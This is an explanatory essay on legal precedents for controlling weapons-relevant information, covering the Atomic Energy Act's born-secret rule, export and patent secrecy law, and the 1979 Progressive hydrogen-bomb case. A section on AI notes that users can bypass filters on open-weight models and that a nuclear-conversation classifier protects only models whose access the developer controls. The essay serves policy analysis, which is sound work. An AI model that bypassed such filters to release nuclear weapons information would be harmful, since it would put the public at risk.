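# Legal precedents for controlling weapons-relevant information rather than materials

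## How law controls information differently from materials

Most arms control concerns physical things such as warheads, enriched uranium, nerve agent and missiles. A smaller body of law restricts information, including designs, measurements, manufacturing instructions and software, because it could help someone build weapons. This law can apply even when no material changes hands. In the United States, its modern form dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which brought nearly all information about atomic energy under government control. Governments have since applied related controls to encryption software, missile technology, files for printing guns, research on bird flu and, in 2025 and 2026, AI models.

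People who want to prohibit dangerous AI capabilities have taken a new interest in these laws because an AI model is a kind of information. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a paper on which AI restrictions US courts would uphold, treats the 1946 act and its successor as a ready precedent for keeping sensitive AI research secret.

### Materials and information

Materials are well suited to bans because inspectors can weigh them, seal them in storage and weigh them again later, and a government that gives them up can destroy them while others watch. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses fixed thresholds of 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly the amounts it thinks a first bomb might need. If a plant's records are short by that much, inspectors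 know there is a problem even if they don't yet know who caused it.

Weighing a stock of material can reveal that some is missing, but copying a design file leaves the original in place, so there is no shortfall to detect. Engineers who change jobs take their knowledge with them. A government that destroys every copy it knows of still can't prove that no others exist.

Other people can also work out the same facts. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, proved that neutrons split the uranium nucleus. According to Quist's chapter *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, laboratories in other countries soon confirmed the result. By early 1939 many physicists could see that a bomb might be possible, and no government could have taken that knowledge back.

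Others may fail to rediscover information that has been withheld, however. In 1940, scientists in the United States chose not to publish a measurement which implied that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists measured the same quantity, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently had they seen the American figure. This is speculative, and it depends on the German mistake as much as on American secrecy. Still, the case illustrates how secrecy can delay a weapons programme, though for an uncertain length of time.

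Knowledge was also only part of what a bomb required. Mark and Scher point out that the basic science was public before the war, and that the weapon itself took an enormous industrial effort. They extend the comparison to AI, likening computer chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science. Model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training, don't fit neatly into this comparison. They can be copied as easily as any other file, but together with the model's architecture they are the working model. Stolen weights are therefore closer to a finished machine than to a set of instructions, because the thief needs only computers to run them, while someone who stole a bomb design would still need plutonium.

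### What the weapons conventions forbid

Two treaties ban whole classes of weapons. Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, member states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. They also promise never to help any state, group of states or international organisation make or acquire biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 contains a similar ban, but it forbids member states to help anyone do what it prohibits.

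Neither treaty contains a list of forbidden knowledge. The chemical convention does have lists, but they are lists of chemicals, and its inspectors check declared stocks and factories against them. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent that member states had declared. The recipes for those agents still exist, and no inspector has the job of finding them. (The biological convention has no inspectorate of its own, so even the germs go largely unchecked.)

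These conventions cover a synthesis route or a genetic sequence only when someone uses it to develop a weapon or to help someone else develop one. Both also commit their members to exchange scientific information for peaceful purposes. Sharing a laboratory protocol could therefore be welcome cooperation or a breach, depending on who sends it to whom and why. The conventions leave decisions about which specific information to restrict to national law and informal groups of exporting countries.

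### Classification

National governments have three main legal tools for controlling information. The most familiar is classification, by which a government marks its own information as secret and limits who may see it. US presidents have set the rules by executive order since 1940. The order Obama signed in December 2009 was still in force in early 2023, when the Congressional Research Service published *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023). Under that order, an official with classifying authority may classify information only after concluding that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The information must also fall within a listed category and be owned by the government, produced by or for it, or under its control.

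This last condition excludes a great deal of information. For example, the order does not allow an official to classify a dangerous discovery that a chemist makes with private money in a private laboratory. Nuclear information is the exception, because Congress made Restricted Data secret by statute from the moment it is created, whoever creates it.

The heaviest duties fall on people who have asked for access to classified information. They generally go through a background check and sign a nondisclosure agreement, and some agree to submit their writing for review before publication. Courts enforce these agreements. When a former CIA employee published a book without submitting it for review, the Supreme Court upheld the government's claim to the profits. An agency can also revoke an employee's security clearance, and the employee often loses the job as a result.

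For everybody else the law is patchy. According to the Congressional Research Service, there is no blanket prohibition on disclosing classified information. The general provisions of the main criminal statute, the Espionage Act of 1917, cover information relating to the national defence and do not mention classified information. A prosecutor also has to prove a particular state of mind, such as reason to believe that the information could injure the United States. Unlawfully gathering, keeping or passing on such information usually carries a maximum of ten years in prison, but the sentence for passing it to a foreign government can be life or, in some circumstances, death. One contractor who gave a classified document to a news website received 63 months in prison.

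Many of these provisions apply to anyone, including journalists, but prosecutors have used them almost entirely against foreign agents and officials who leaked information. As of 2017, the US government had never prosecuted a traditional news organisation for publishing leaked secrets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (2017). Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime to disclose or keep a much wider range of government information.

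### Export licensing

Export law applies regardless of who owns the information. Its core is the control list, which is published and names the items, software and technology that need a licence to export. The United States has two main lists. The State Department's list covers arms and the technical data needed to design, make, operate or repair them. The Commerce Department's list mostly covers dual-use items, which have both civilian and weapons uses. Each entry on the Commerce list has a number, a description and a reason for the control (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*).

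Export control lists cover information in its own right. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for dual-use controls count software and technology as items, just like machine parts, and define technology as information, "in tangible or intangible form", needed to develop, produce or use an item. Exports can therefore take place without a physical shipment. These are usually called intangible transfers. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, written for its own researchers, give emails, conversations, video sessions and cloud downloads as examples. Even a conversation inside the United States can count as an export if it reveals controlled technology to a foreign person; the law calls this a deemed export.

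Export law requires a licence only when controlled technology is transferred to a foreign recipient, so an American company may invent such technology, improve it and sell it to other Americans without one. Most export regimes also exempt information that is already public. Publishing information can therefore remove it from control altogether, and several of the hardest disputes have been about this.

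A company that needs a licence applies to the Commerce Department. The departments of State, Defense and Energy may review the application and have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the dispute can go up to the president. Officials may also refuse a licence for an unlisted item if the buyer wants it for a military use or is known to be involved in weapons proliferation. An applicant can appeal on the ground that foreign suppliers already offer something comparable in sufficient quantity, since the refusal would then achieve little. This is a serious argument when the export is information, because one foreign website may be enough to meet the quantity test.

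The penalties are heavier than those for most leaks. According to the *Penalties* page of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs these export controls, a criminal violation can bring 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. As of January 2025, administrative fines, which don't require a criminal conviction, could reach $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The office can also bar a person from taking any part in exports, and other businesses may not help that person export. For a company that depends on foreign sales, this ban may be the worst penalty.

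The office does use these powers over software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY2025 BIS Annual Report* puts total penalties for 2025 at about $324 million. Of this, $95 million came from Cadence Design Systems, which had exported chip-design software and hardware to foreign parties on a US government restricted list. Investigators can trace a commercial sale like Cadence's through its customers and payments, but they have much less to follow when one person emails a file to a friend.

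### Secrecy orders

The third tool works through the patent system. A patent applicant must describe the invention fully, and the patent office ordinarily publishes that description. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* lets the government block publication. If the Commissioner of Patents thinks that publication might harm national security, the Commissioner must let defence agencies inspect the application. If one of them concludes that publication would do harm, the Commissioner must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and withhold the patent. This applies even to inventors who have never worked for the government or taken its money.

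An order lasts for up to a year, and the agency can have it renewed each year by affirming that the national interest still requires it. In wartime or a declared national emergency, it continues without renewal. The inventor may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and may claim compensation for damage the order causes and for any government use of the invention. If they cannot agree on a sum, the agency may pay the inventor up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair.

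An inventor who violates a secrecy order can lose the patent application and every claim to compensation. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalty* provision in the same chapter, anyone who knows of the order and wilfully discloses the invention also faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. These penalties are mild compared with those in export law. A larger weakness is that secrecy orders depend on the inventor applying for a patent. Someone who posts the idea online without applying is not subject to a secrecy order, though they may be breaking another law.

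### Prior restraint

Unlike a ban on plutonium, a ban on publishing a weapon design restricts speech. In the United States, that brings in the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech. The central concept is prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it happens rather than punishing it afterward. US courts presume such orders to be unconstitutional. Mark and Scher summarise the exception as speech that poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

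The rule against blocking publication in advance matters more for weapons information than for most other speech. Damages for libel can repair some of the harm afterwards, but imprisoning someone for publishing a weapon design does not make the design secret again. Only an order before publication could keep the information contained, and that is the remedy American judges are most reluctant to grant. They have been more willing to enforce secrecy against people who signed an agreement to keep it, which is one reason classification works better on employees than on outsiders.

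A licensing system also raises the problem of prior restraint, because the speaker has to ask permission first. Mark and Scher expect courts to be more lenient toward licensing if it has proper procedural safeguards. They think a rule requiring developers to get approval before releasing an AI model would probably survive, while a scheme to classify AI research would face the full presumption against prior restraint. They also think the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. These are predictions, and their paper describes the law on software as unsettled.

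### Four questions for each case

The laws that follow differ in age, subject and severity, but they can be compared by asking what each one forbade, how anyone could have noticed a breach, what the courts allowed, and whether the information stayed contained. A law might forbid knowing something, publishing it, sending it abroad or helping a particular person with it. Inspections usually reveal breaches involving materials, but a breach involving information may come to light through a patent filing, a customer's payment, an informer, or the publication itself, when it is too late to contain the information. Sometimes the courts never ruled, because the government dropped the case or the dispute became moot. Information can also stay contained for reasons unrelated to the law, as the graphite measurement did when the Germans got their own figure wrong.

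## Restricted Data: nuclear information that is secret from its creation

The Atomic Energy Act became law on 1 August 1946 and moved the bomb programme from the army to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The first draft, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945, would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only the related technical information. According to Quist, drafters found it hard to draw a line between the two. News of Soviet atomic spying in the United States and Canada broke early in 1946, while Congress was still debating the bill, and some people already worried that the Espionage Act was too weak to protect atomic secrets. The final version controlled nearly all nuclear information.

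### The definition and the ways out of it

The act defined Restricted Data by subject, as "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to produce power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which replaced the first act and is still in force, added weapon design to the definition and slightly changed the wording.

The definition covers "all" data on the three subjects, so the data are Restricted Data from the moment someone produces them, without anyone having to read a document and decide that it is sensitive. They remain so until an official releases them. Such information is usually called "born secret" or "born classified". Nuclear information that officials overlook therefore stays secret, whereas it would be open under ordinary classification.

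The executive order on classification doesn't cover privately owned information, but the rules on Restricted Data do. The newsletter Secrecy News once gave the example of a citizen who scribbles an idea for a weapon design on a napkin, which the government could in theory claim. The act doesn't forbid having such an idea, only passing it to a person who lacks authority to receive it. Quist points out that an inventor without a security clearance could create Restricted Data and then have no right to keep it.

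Section 142 of the 1954 act sets out how information leaves the category, mainly through declassification. The Commission, whose role has since passed to the Department of Energy, must release data that it finds can be published "without undue risk" to the common defence and security. The 1946 test was stricter and allowed release only if publication would not adversely affect defence and security. The newer test gives officials more room for judgement, and the act also requires them to keep the whole category under continuous review. Congress made these changes because it wanted American companies to build power reactors and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries.

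Information can also leave the category and remain secret. If the energy and defence departments agree that it mainly concerns the military use of weapons, such as where they are deployed, they can move it to a class called Formerly Restricted Data, which soldiers can see with ordinary military clearances. A similar procedure covers intelligence about other countries' nuclear programmes. Quist infers from this that a foreign government's own nuclear research counts as Restricted Data in American law until someone removes it.

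The department's current rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), is milder than the statute. New information that fits the definition is presumed secret only until the director of the Office of Classification reviews it. The director considers, among other things, whether the information is already so widely known that classifying it would make the system less credible, whether releasing it would significantly help an adversary or a terrorist, and how the public would benefit from seeing it. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the director can't classify it. The rule presumes that basic physics, most civilian reactor technology and general descriptions of how to produce nuclear material are unclassified, and that detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in producing nuclear material are classified.

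Quist doubted that the earlier, 1998 version of this rule was consistent with the act. On Quist's reading, the act itself makes the information secret and gives officials only the power to release it, so no director can "classify" Restricted Data or decline to. The disagreement leaves a private inventor unsure whether a new idea is already secret or becomes secret when an official signs something.

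Information can legally remain secret even after a leak lets anyone look it up. Under the rule, the department will consider declassifying information after a sufficiently authoritative or credible disclosure, but it has no duty to do so. People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or correct anything they see in print, because a comment could reveal which of several published claims is true.

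Reversing a deliberate release is harder. Officials long understood the act to mean that Restricted Data, once declassified, could never become secret again. In August 2011 the department asked Congress to change this, in a letter archived by the FAS Project on Government Secrecy. The current rule lets the director classify new information in an already open subject, unless the information has spread widely in the open literature.

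### Crimes and injunctions

The act does not punish every disclosure by an outsider. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, summarise the main offences as communicating, receiving or tampering with Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe the data will be used to injure it. The statute treats an advantage to a foreign nation the same way. Disclosure with intent carries a maximum sentence of life in prison, and disclosure with reason to believe carries a maximum of ten years. A separate provision for current and former officials and contractors requires no proof of intended harm, but it carries only a fine.

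An engineer with no government connection who posted a new enrichment idea online, without intending harm or having reason to expect it, might therefore have committed no crime under these provisions, even though the idea was secret. This gap makes injunctions more important. The Attorney General may ask a court for one against anyone who "is about to" violate the act. Such an order is a prior restraint, and it can protect the secret only if the government learns of the plan in time. The government has gone to court against an unwilling private party only once, in 1979, over a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb.

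### Secrets the government never owned

Otherwise the government has mostly relied on asking people to withhold information or stop research, and they have mostly agreed. In March 1950 the Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed the printing plates and 3,000 copies that it had already printed. In the second half of the 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop private research on gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and all four stopped. The Commission had earlier given these companies permits for access to Restricted Data.

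In a public notice of 1 August 1972, the Commission also told "any person" working on methods of isotope separation to notify it once they had demonstrated a process, so that it could advise them on classification. These methods include uranium enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits most easily. The notice shows that the Commission expected to learn of private secrets largely from the people who had them.

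The number of private inventions the government has classified is uncertain. FAS's *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* describes an Australian method, SILEX, as the only known case. Secrecy News later made a similar claim, then corrected it after hearing from two officials. Bryan Siebert, a former director of the Office of Classification, recalled that in the early 1970s the government had considered some of the laser fusion technology of KMS Fusion, a private company, to be classified. Laser fusion uses lasers to crush and heat a pellet of hydrogen fuel until its atoms fuse, and the physics overlaps with that of the hydrogen bomb. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, then the office's director, knew of at least one other case, involving a process like AVLIS (atomic vapor laser isotope separation), in which lasers pick out uranium-235 atoms from a hot vapour.

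Both accounts are brief recollections, and neither official said exactly what became secret or what happened to the inventors. Siebert also warned that the Wikipedia account of the KMS affair was wrong in many ways. But the two men had run the office that makes these decisions, so their accounts are good evidence that SILEX was not the first. Weston-Dawkes added that the department had long approached people in the private sector whose work needed review.

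Public interest groups objected to the idea of private Restricted Data, and in 1998 the department adopted a safeguard under which only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify privately generated information. They must do so in writing and can't delegate the decision. The department must also announce the decision in the *Federal Register*, the government's official gazette, though the notice need not give any details. The current rule keeps all of these provisions.

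The first such notice concerned SILEX, short for separation of isotopes by laser excitation, a process that Australian scientists had developed in 1992. Pulsed lasers excite the molecules of uranium hexafluoride that contain uranium-235, so that a plant can separate them from the rest. By 2001 the American enrichment company USEC had acquired the process from its developer, Silex Systems. It was expected to be cheaper than existing methods, but a country could use it to make bomb material as well as reactor fuel. On 26 June 2001 the department announced that certain information about the process was Restricted Data.

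The owners did not contest the classification, and an official called the process "non-adversarial", according to Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001). Nobody therefore asked a court whether the government may constitutionally make a private invention secret, and the 1979 case had ended without an appeal ruling. The classification was also partial, since the general principle of SILEX is public but the details needed to make it work are supposed to be secret. A later paper from Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, discussed unclassified details of how well SILEX could enrich uranium.

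SILEX became a business despite its secrecy. Global Laser Enrichment, which holds the rights to the process, applied in August 2025 to build a plant near Paducah, Kentucky. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2026), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, approved it in December 2026 after a 16-month review and described it as the world's first commercial laser enrichment plant. The agency had not authorised a new commercial enrichment plant of any kind for more than a decade (gHale, 2026, *KY Uranium Enrichment Plant Gains License Approval*).

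The Code of Federal Regulations' *Permits for Access to Restricted Data* (1976) gives American firms conditional access to some Restricted Data if they have a civilian use for it, but never to weapon designs. The conditions are strictest for isotope separation. An applicant must show that it is free of foreign control and that it has either the skill and money to take part in large-scale enrichment or a business use for centrifuges. It must report its technical findings to the department every quarter and license its resulting inventions to the government at reasonable royalties. Permit holders also give up any claim to damages if the government later puts a secrecy order on a patent application from the work.

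### A company preparing to be classified

LIS Technologies, a start-up in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, is the clearest current example of a firm whose technology may become Restricted Data. It is developing another laser enrichment process, CRISLA, which it has patented. In March 2025 LIS Technologies (2025) announced a "non-possessing" facility clearance from the NRC, which let it seek security clearances for key employees but not hold secrets on its premises. The company said it was confident that the Department of Energy would eventually make the technology Restricted Data. Its chairman told Science Times (2025) that this would follow a successful demonstration, and expected the patent to leave the public domain then.

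The company has prepared by building a secure room before it has anything secret to put there. On 11 February 2026 its chairman, Yu, sent the NRC a security plan for a "closed area" at its demonstration plant (*Submittal of the Standard Practice Procedures Plan*, 2026). Yu wanted the agency to inspect and approve the area before the department declared the technology secret. On 17 June the NRC's project manager, Rowley, asked for more detail within ten days and expected to finish the review by the end of August (*Request for Additional Information Regarding Standard Practice Procedures Plan*, 2026).

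It took somewhat longer. On 8 October LIS Technologies (2026) announced its first shipment of uranium hexafluoride for the demonstration, and a week later it reported that the NRC had approved the security plan (LIS Technologies, 2026). There is no sign yet of the *Federal Register* notice that classification would require.

On a strict reading of the statute, the secret parts of the process have been Restricted Data all along, but the company and its regulators act as though they will become so on the day the Secretary signs. That is probably the only practical way to run such a system, since a firm can't set up security for an idea before having it. However, it leaves valuable information without that security for a time. Removing a published patent from official databases also won't remove the copies that other people have made.

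Enrichment companies cooperate because they need uranium, a plant licence that the government can refuse, and usually government goodwill. They also have commercial reasons to keep the details from competitors. Someone who works out a weapon design at home needs nothing from the NRC, so the companies' record of cooperation is weak evidence of how that person would behave.

### Unclassified know-how sent abroad

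A lot of useful nuclear knowledge is not secret, including much of what engineers know about running civilian reactors. The act deals with this by restricting whom Americans may help. Section 57b bars them from taking part, directly or indirectly, in producing special nuclear material (plutonium and certain kinds of enriched uranium) outside the United States unless the Secretary of Energy authorises it. Reactors make plutonium as they run, so this covers ordinary reactor engineering too. The Department of Energy's detailed rule, Part 810 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, gives general permission for many kinds of help to a list of friendly countries and requires specific authorisation for other countries, including China. The rule does not cover information that is already public.

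The regulated community is small. PolicyRisk's *Energy Department Extends Paperwork for Foreign Atomic Energy Help* reports the department's estimate that 303 respondents file a total of 681 responses a year.

The best-known prosecution is that of Allen Ho, a nuclear engineer and naturalised American citizen who ran a consulting firm. Without the department's authorisation, Ho recruited experts in the United States to help China General Nuclear Power, a state-owned company, with reactor components, fuel and computer codes. Prosecutors charged him in 2016, and he pleaded guilty in January 2017 to conspiring to violate section 57b. A judge sentenced him to two years in prison that August.

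Prosecutors in the case had to show that Ho had wilfully given a kind of help that needed permission. They did not have to prove that any document was secret, or, as the Restricted Data offences would have required, that he intended or had reason to expect the information to harm the United States or benefit a foreign country. Hiring consultants also leaves contracts, travel records and payments for investigators to find. In these respects Part 810 is easier to enforce than the born-secret rule, but it does not stop an American from sharing the same knowledge with other Americans or with the public.

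### Could an AI model be Restricted Data?

Zhang and Henderson, two Princeton researchers, argue that the born-secret rule may already apply to AI, because the act applies to a weapon design regardless of how someone arrived at it. They cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 from public sources. By their account, the government then classified his work. If a model combines public facts into a workable design, its answer could likewise be Restricted Data, and giving that answer to a user could be an illegal communication. They add that the Secretary of Energy or the NRC could subpoena a developer to examine a suspect model.

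Zhang and Henderson then ask whether the model itself could be secret, distinguishing open weights from closed ones. Anyone can run a model whose weights are published, and users can remove or bypass its filters. If those weights contain nuclear secrets that people can retrieve, they think the weights, or at least the part responsible, might be Restricted Data from the moment training encoded the information. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can filter the model's outputs, so they suggest that perhaps only the dangerous outputs would be secret in that case.

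This distinction makes practical sense, but it fits the statute badly. The act defines Restricted Data by what the data concern, so a bomb design remains secret even if its owner keeps it locked away. If weights can contain Restricted Data, closed weights can too, and a company would be storing nuclear secrets on computers that uncleared employees use every day. Zhang and Henderson also describe current safeguards as fairly porous, which weakens the case for treating a filtered model as harmless. The distinction works better as advice to officials about which models to worry about first.

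Intent is another difficulty, since developers don't train chatbots in order to arm anyone. Zhang and Henderson answer that the judge in the 1979 case seemed to infer reason to believe in injury from how dangerous the information itself was. They also note that AI companies have publicly warned about such risks. In October 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote that frontier models were substantially closer to posing real dangers in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters. A prosecutor could cite that statement against the company, which would perversely reward developers for keeping quiet about dangers they had found. The 1979 ruling was also a preliminary order from a single trial court, and it doesn't bind other courts.

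The department's own rule would also be an obstacle. If model-generated designs count as privately generated information, the Secretary would have to classify them personally and publish a notice, and even a vague notice might prompt people to look for the model. Mark and Scher argue that classifying AI research would face the full presumption against prior restraint. Their argument applies here with some force, at least to outputs that only rearrange public facts.

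Even if the federal power is rarely used, it might displace state laws. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for mass casualties from weapons their models helped to create, but the governor vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act could have overridden the nuclear part of the bill anyway, because federal law may leave no room for state law on that subject. They want the federal government to publish clear thresholds and a testing process that small developers can use, covering both open models and AI agents that might reconstruct a secret by doing research. But they end by asking whether restricting information is the right tool once an ordinary person's chatbot can rebuild the secret, and whether governments should focus on later steps towards a weapon instead.

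Testing is also awkward because developers generally can't see the secrets they are testing for. When OpenAI released its o3-mini model in January 2025, it said that its nuclear tests had used only unclassified information and that a full assessment would need the Department of Energy's help. In 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that maintains the weapons stockpile. Government specialists tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge and drew up a list of warning signs. The list was sensitive but not classified, so engineers without clearances could use it.

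Anthropic used that list to build a classifier, a second AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. In August 2025 the company reported that the classifier was right 96 per cent of the time in preliminary tests and was already running on some of Claude's traffic. Those tests measured how well the classifier recognised worrying conversations, not whether Claude contained any secret information. The method also works only while the company controls access to the model, so it offers no protection once someone has downloaded a model's weights.

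## The 1979 court order against an article on the hydrogen bomb

In March 1979 a federal judge ordered *The Progressive*, a left-wing American monthly, not to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, said he had pieced the design together from encyclopedias, interviews and factory tours. The case tested whether Restricted Data, nuclear information that is secret from its creation, can include something a member of the public works out, and whether a court may stop a magazine from printing it.

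### How Morland worked out the design

Morland was a freelance writer and former air force captain who had taken only a few undergraduate science courses. He wanted the United States to give up its nuclear weapons and thought secrecy kept ordinary people from arguing about them. Morland (2005) later wrote that he also wanted to provoke a test case against the Atomic Energy Act.

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb, the kind dropped on Japan, to set off a second stage in which hydrogen nuclei fuse. How the first explosion sets off the second was still officially secret. In January 1978 Morland asked a physics seminar at the University of Alabama whether anybody knew how. A student from Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where a government factory made bomb parts, suggested that radiation set off the second stage. Morland then looked up the bomb in two encyclopedias and found unsigned drawings that didn't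 match. One accompanied an article by Edward Teller, the physicist who had helped invent the bomb.

Morland interviewed five prominent experts, but he recalled that none of them both knew the secret and was willing to help. *The Progressive* gave him $500 for travel, and he took the unclassified tours of six of the seven factories that made components. That November he showed Teller's drawing to a veteran of the wartime bomb project, who said something was missing from it. This led Morland to combine the two drawings.

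Anyone could have used Morland's sources, but some were people who had worked on weapons, and he tested his guesses by watching how they reacted. He told the court that a better-qualified person working for a foreign country could have done the same thing faster.

### From a request for cuts to an injunction

The government learned of the article from copies sent to the Department of Energy. Samuel Day, the magazine's managing editor, had mailed drafts to outside reviewers. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) recounts that one reviewer passed a draft to George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, who urged the magazine not to print it and gave it to the department when the editors refused. DeVolpi, Marsh and their two colleagues are physicists who had reviewed the article and later gave evidence against the injunction. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the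 trial judge, Warren, found that Day also had a copy delivered to the department on 27 February and asked it to check the technical details.

On 1 March the department's general counsel telephoned the editors and asked them not to publish. The next day another official offered to help rewrite the secret passages so that the rest could appear. The government wanted to remove about a fifth of the text. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish unless the government promptly obtained a restraining order. The government sued on 8 March and got a temporary order on 9 March. At the hearing, Judge Warren remarked, "You can't speak freely when you are dead." In *Wrestling with Leviathan*, the magazine's editor, Knoll, complained that Warren had granted the order without reading the manuscript.

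On 26 March Warren announced that he was ready to grant a preliminary injunction, which would last until a full trial. He first gave the two sides a few hours to consider mediation by a panel of weapons scientists and media representatives, chaired by a lawyer or retired judge. He was responding to a brief from the Federation of American Scientists, which had urged a settlement and warned that similar conflicts might arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. The two sides did not agree to mediate, and Warren issued the injunction that day. As far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

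### Judge Warren's reasoning

Warren first held that the statute's ban on disclosing Restricted Data covered printing it in a magazine, and that the statute was neither too vague nor too broad to be constitutional.

Warren then had to overcome the presumption against prior restraint, and he relied on two Supreme Court cases. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Court had described a very narrow exception for national security, such as for the sailing dates of troop ships and the location of troops in wartime. Warren reasoned that a nuclear war could start without warning, so publishing the design of a hydrogen bomb in peacetime was comparable to publishing troop movements in wartime.

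The other case was *New York Times v. United States* (1971), in which the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a leaked secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart, writing for himself and one other justice, would have allowed an order only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Warren found that the government had met this test in the hydrogen bomb case. The Pentagon Papers, he reasoned, were historical material whose release threatened little more than embarrassment. He also thought it vital that Congress had passed a specific statute on nuclear information, but said he would have granted the injunction even without it.

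Warren's account of the danger fits Stewart's test poorly. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because the work takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. He thought the article "could possibly" help a medium-sized country build one faster by steering it away from some approaches that don't work. A head start on a project that would take years is hard to describe as immediate damage. Several newspapers also complained in a brief to the appeal court that Warren had misquoted Stewart by asking for a "likelihood" of harm where Stewart had required near certainty.

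Warren seems to have decided the case on the difference between the two possible mistakes. A later court could correct the mistake if he wrongly stopped the article, but nobody could reverse a nuclear war. This is a serious argument, but it lets the size of a disaster make up for doubt about whether it will happen. A court could use the same reasoning to suppress almost anything with a small chance of contributing to a large enough catastrophe, and Stewart seems to have chosen the word "surely" to prevent that.

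On the act's intent requirement, Knoll and Day swore that they had no reason to believe anyone would use the article to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation. Warren found that the defendants did have such a reason, but he gave little explanation beyond saying that not all the data were publicly available. The government argued that its officials had given the editors reason to believe it by telling them that the article contained Restricted Data. Warren recorded those warnings without saying whether he relied on them. If a warning is enough, an official can satisfy the intent requirement by telephoning the publisher. The defence argued on appeal that the act required proof of bad faith, but no higher court ruled on the question.

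### Can public facts add up to a secret?

The government argued that it could restrict even public information if someone drew it together in a way that made it dangerous. Warren had some sympathy with this. He observed that a writer needs skill to see which published facts matter, and gave the example of G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Even an idea that looks obvious afterwards can save a weapons programme time. Warren recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had overlooked a basic feature of the chain reaction, and that nobody noticed the mistake for about a year.

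Against this, the defence quoted Judge Learned Hand's opinion in an espionage case, *United States v. Heine*. Hand had written that once information is public, a foreign government gains no forbidden advantage from someone "condensing and rearranging it".

The scientists disagreed about how much work it took to get from published material to Morland's article. Theodore Postol, a physicist with no experience of weapons research, swore that any competent physicist who saw Teller's encyclopedia drawing could reach Morland's conclusions within hours. Seven other physicists supported him in nearly identical statements. Ray Kidder, a senior weapons physicist at the Livermore laboratory, called the evidence of one of the government's main experts misleading and partly wrong. Hans Bethe, whose own article on the hydrogen bomb the Atomic Energy Commission had cut in 1950, swore for the government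 that the manuscript's design concepts did not appear in the public literature. He thought turning the published material into Morland's text would take extensive analysis and creativity.

Kidder and Bethe narrowed the dispute in private letters. Kidder wrote that a foreign research team would certainly find the relevant articles, compare them, and deduce the secret. Bethe replied that their disagreement came down to whether one considered those articles separately or together. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had asked for an independent panel of experts, but Warren thought a panel would only add to the opinions on each side.

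Warren didn't have to decide whether a pure compilation can be secret, because his ruling depended on at least one idea that he considered new. The government said the article revealed three concepts: separate stages, compression and radiation coupling. Warren thought information on the first two might already be public, but he found no earlier publication that revealed radiation coupling. According to Knoll, the government eventually conceded that two of the three concepts were public and said Morland had got the third wrong.

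### Secret reports on open shelves

In May 1979 a researcher for the ACLU found a Livermore report on weapons tests, UCRL-4725, on an open shelf in the Los Alamos library. The government had declassified it by mistake, along with a similar report, UCRL-5280, and both had been available for several years. The government agreed in a formal statement to the court that UCRL-5280 revealed all three concepts. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the government could not suppress what it had released.

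The government replied that it had removed the reports as soon as it discovered the mistake. It dismissed the newspaper, magazine and encyclopedia articles that the defence had collected as "literature of speculation". Warren (1979) accepted both points in his 15 June ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. He held that declassifying a report by mistake did not legally put it in the public domain. He also examined a *Milwaukee Sentinel* article that mentioned the relevant kind of radiation, but found it too vague and tentative to count.

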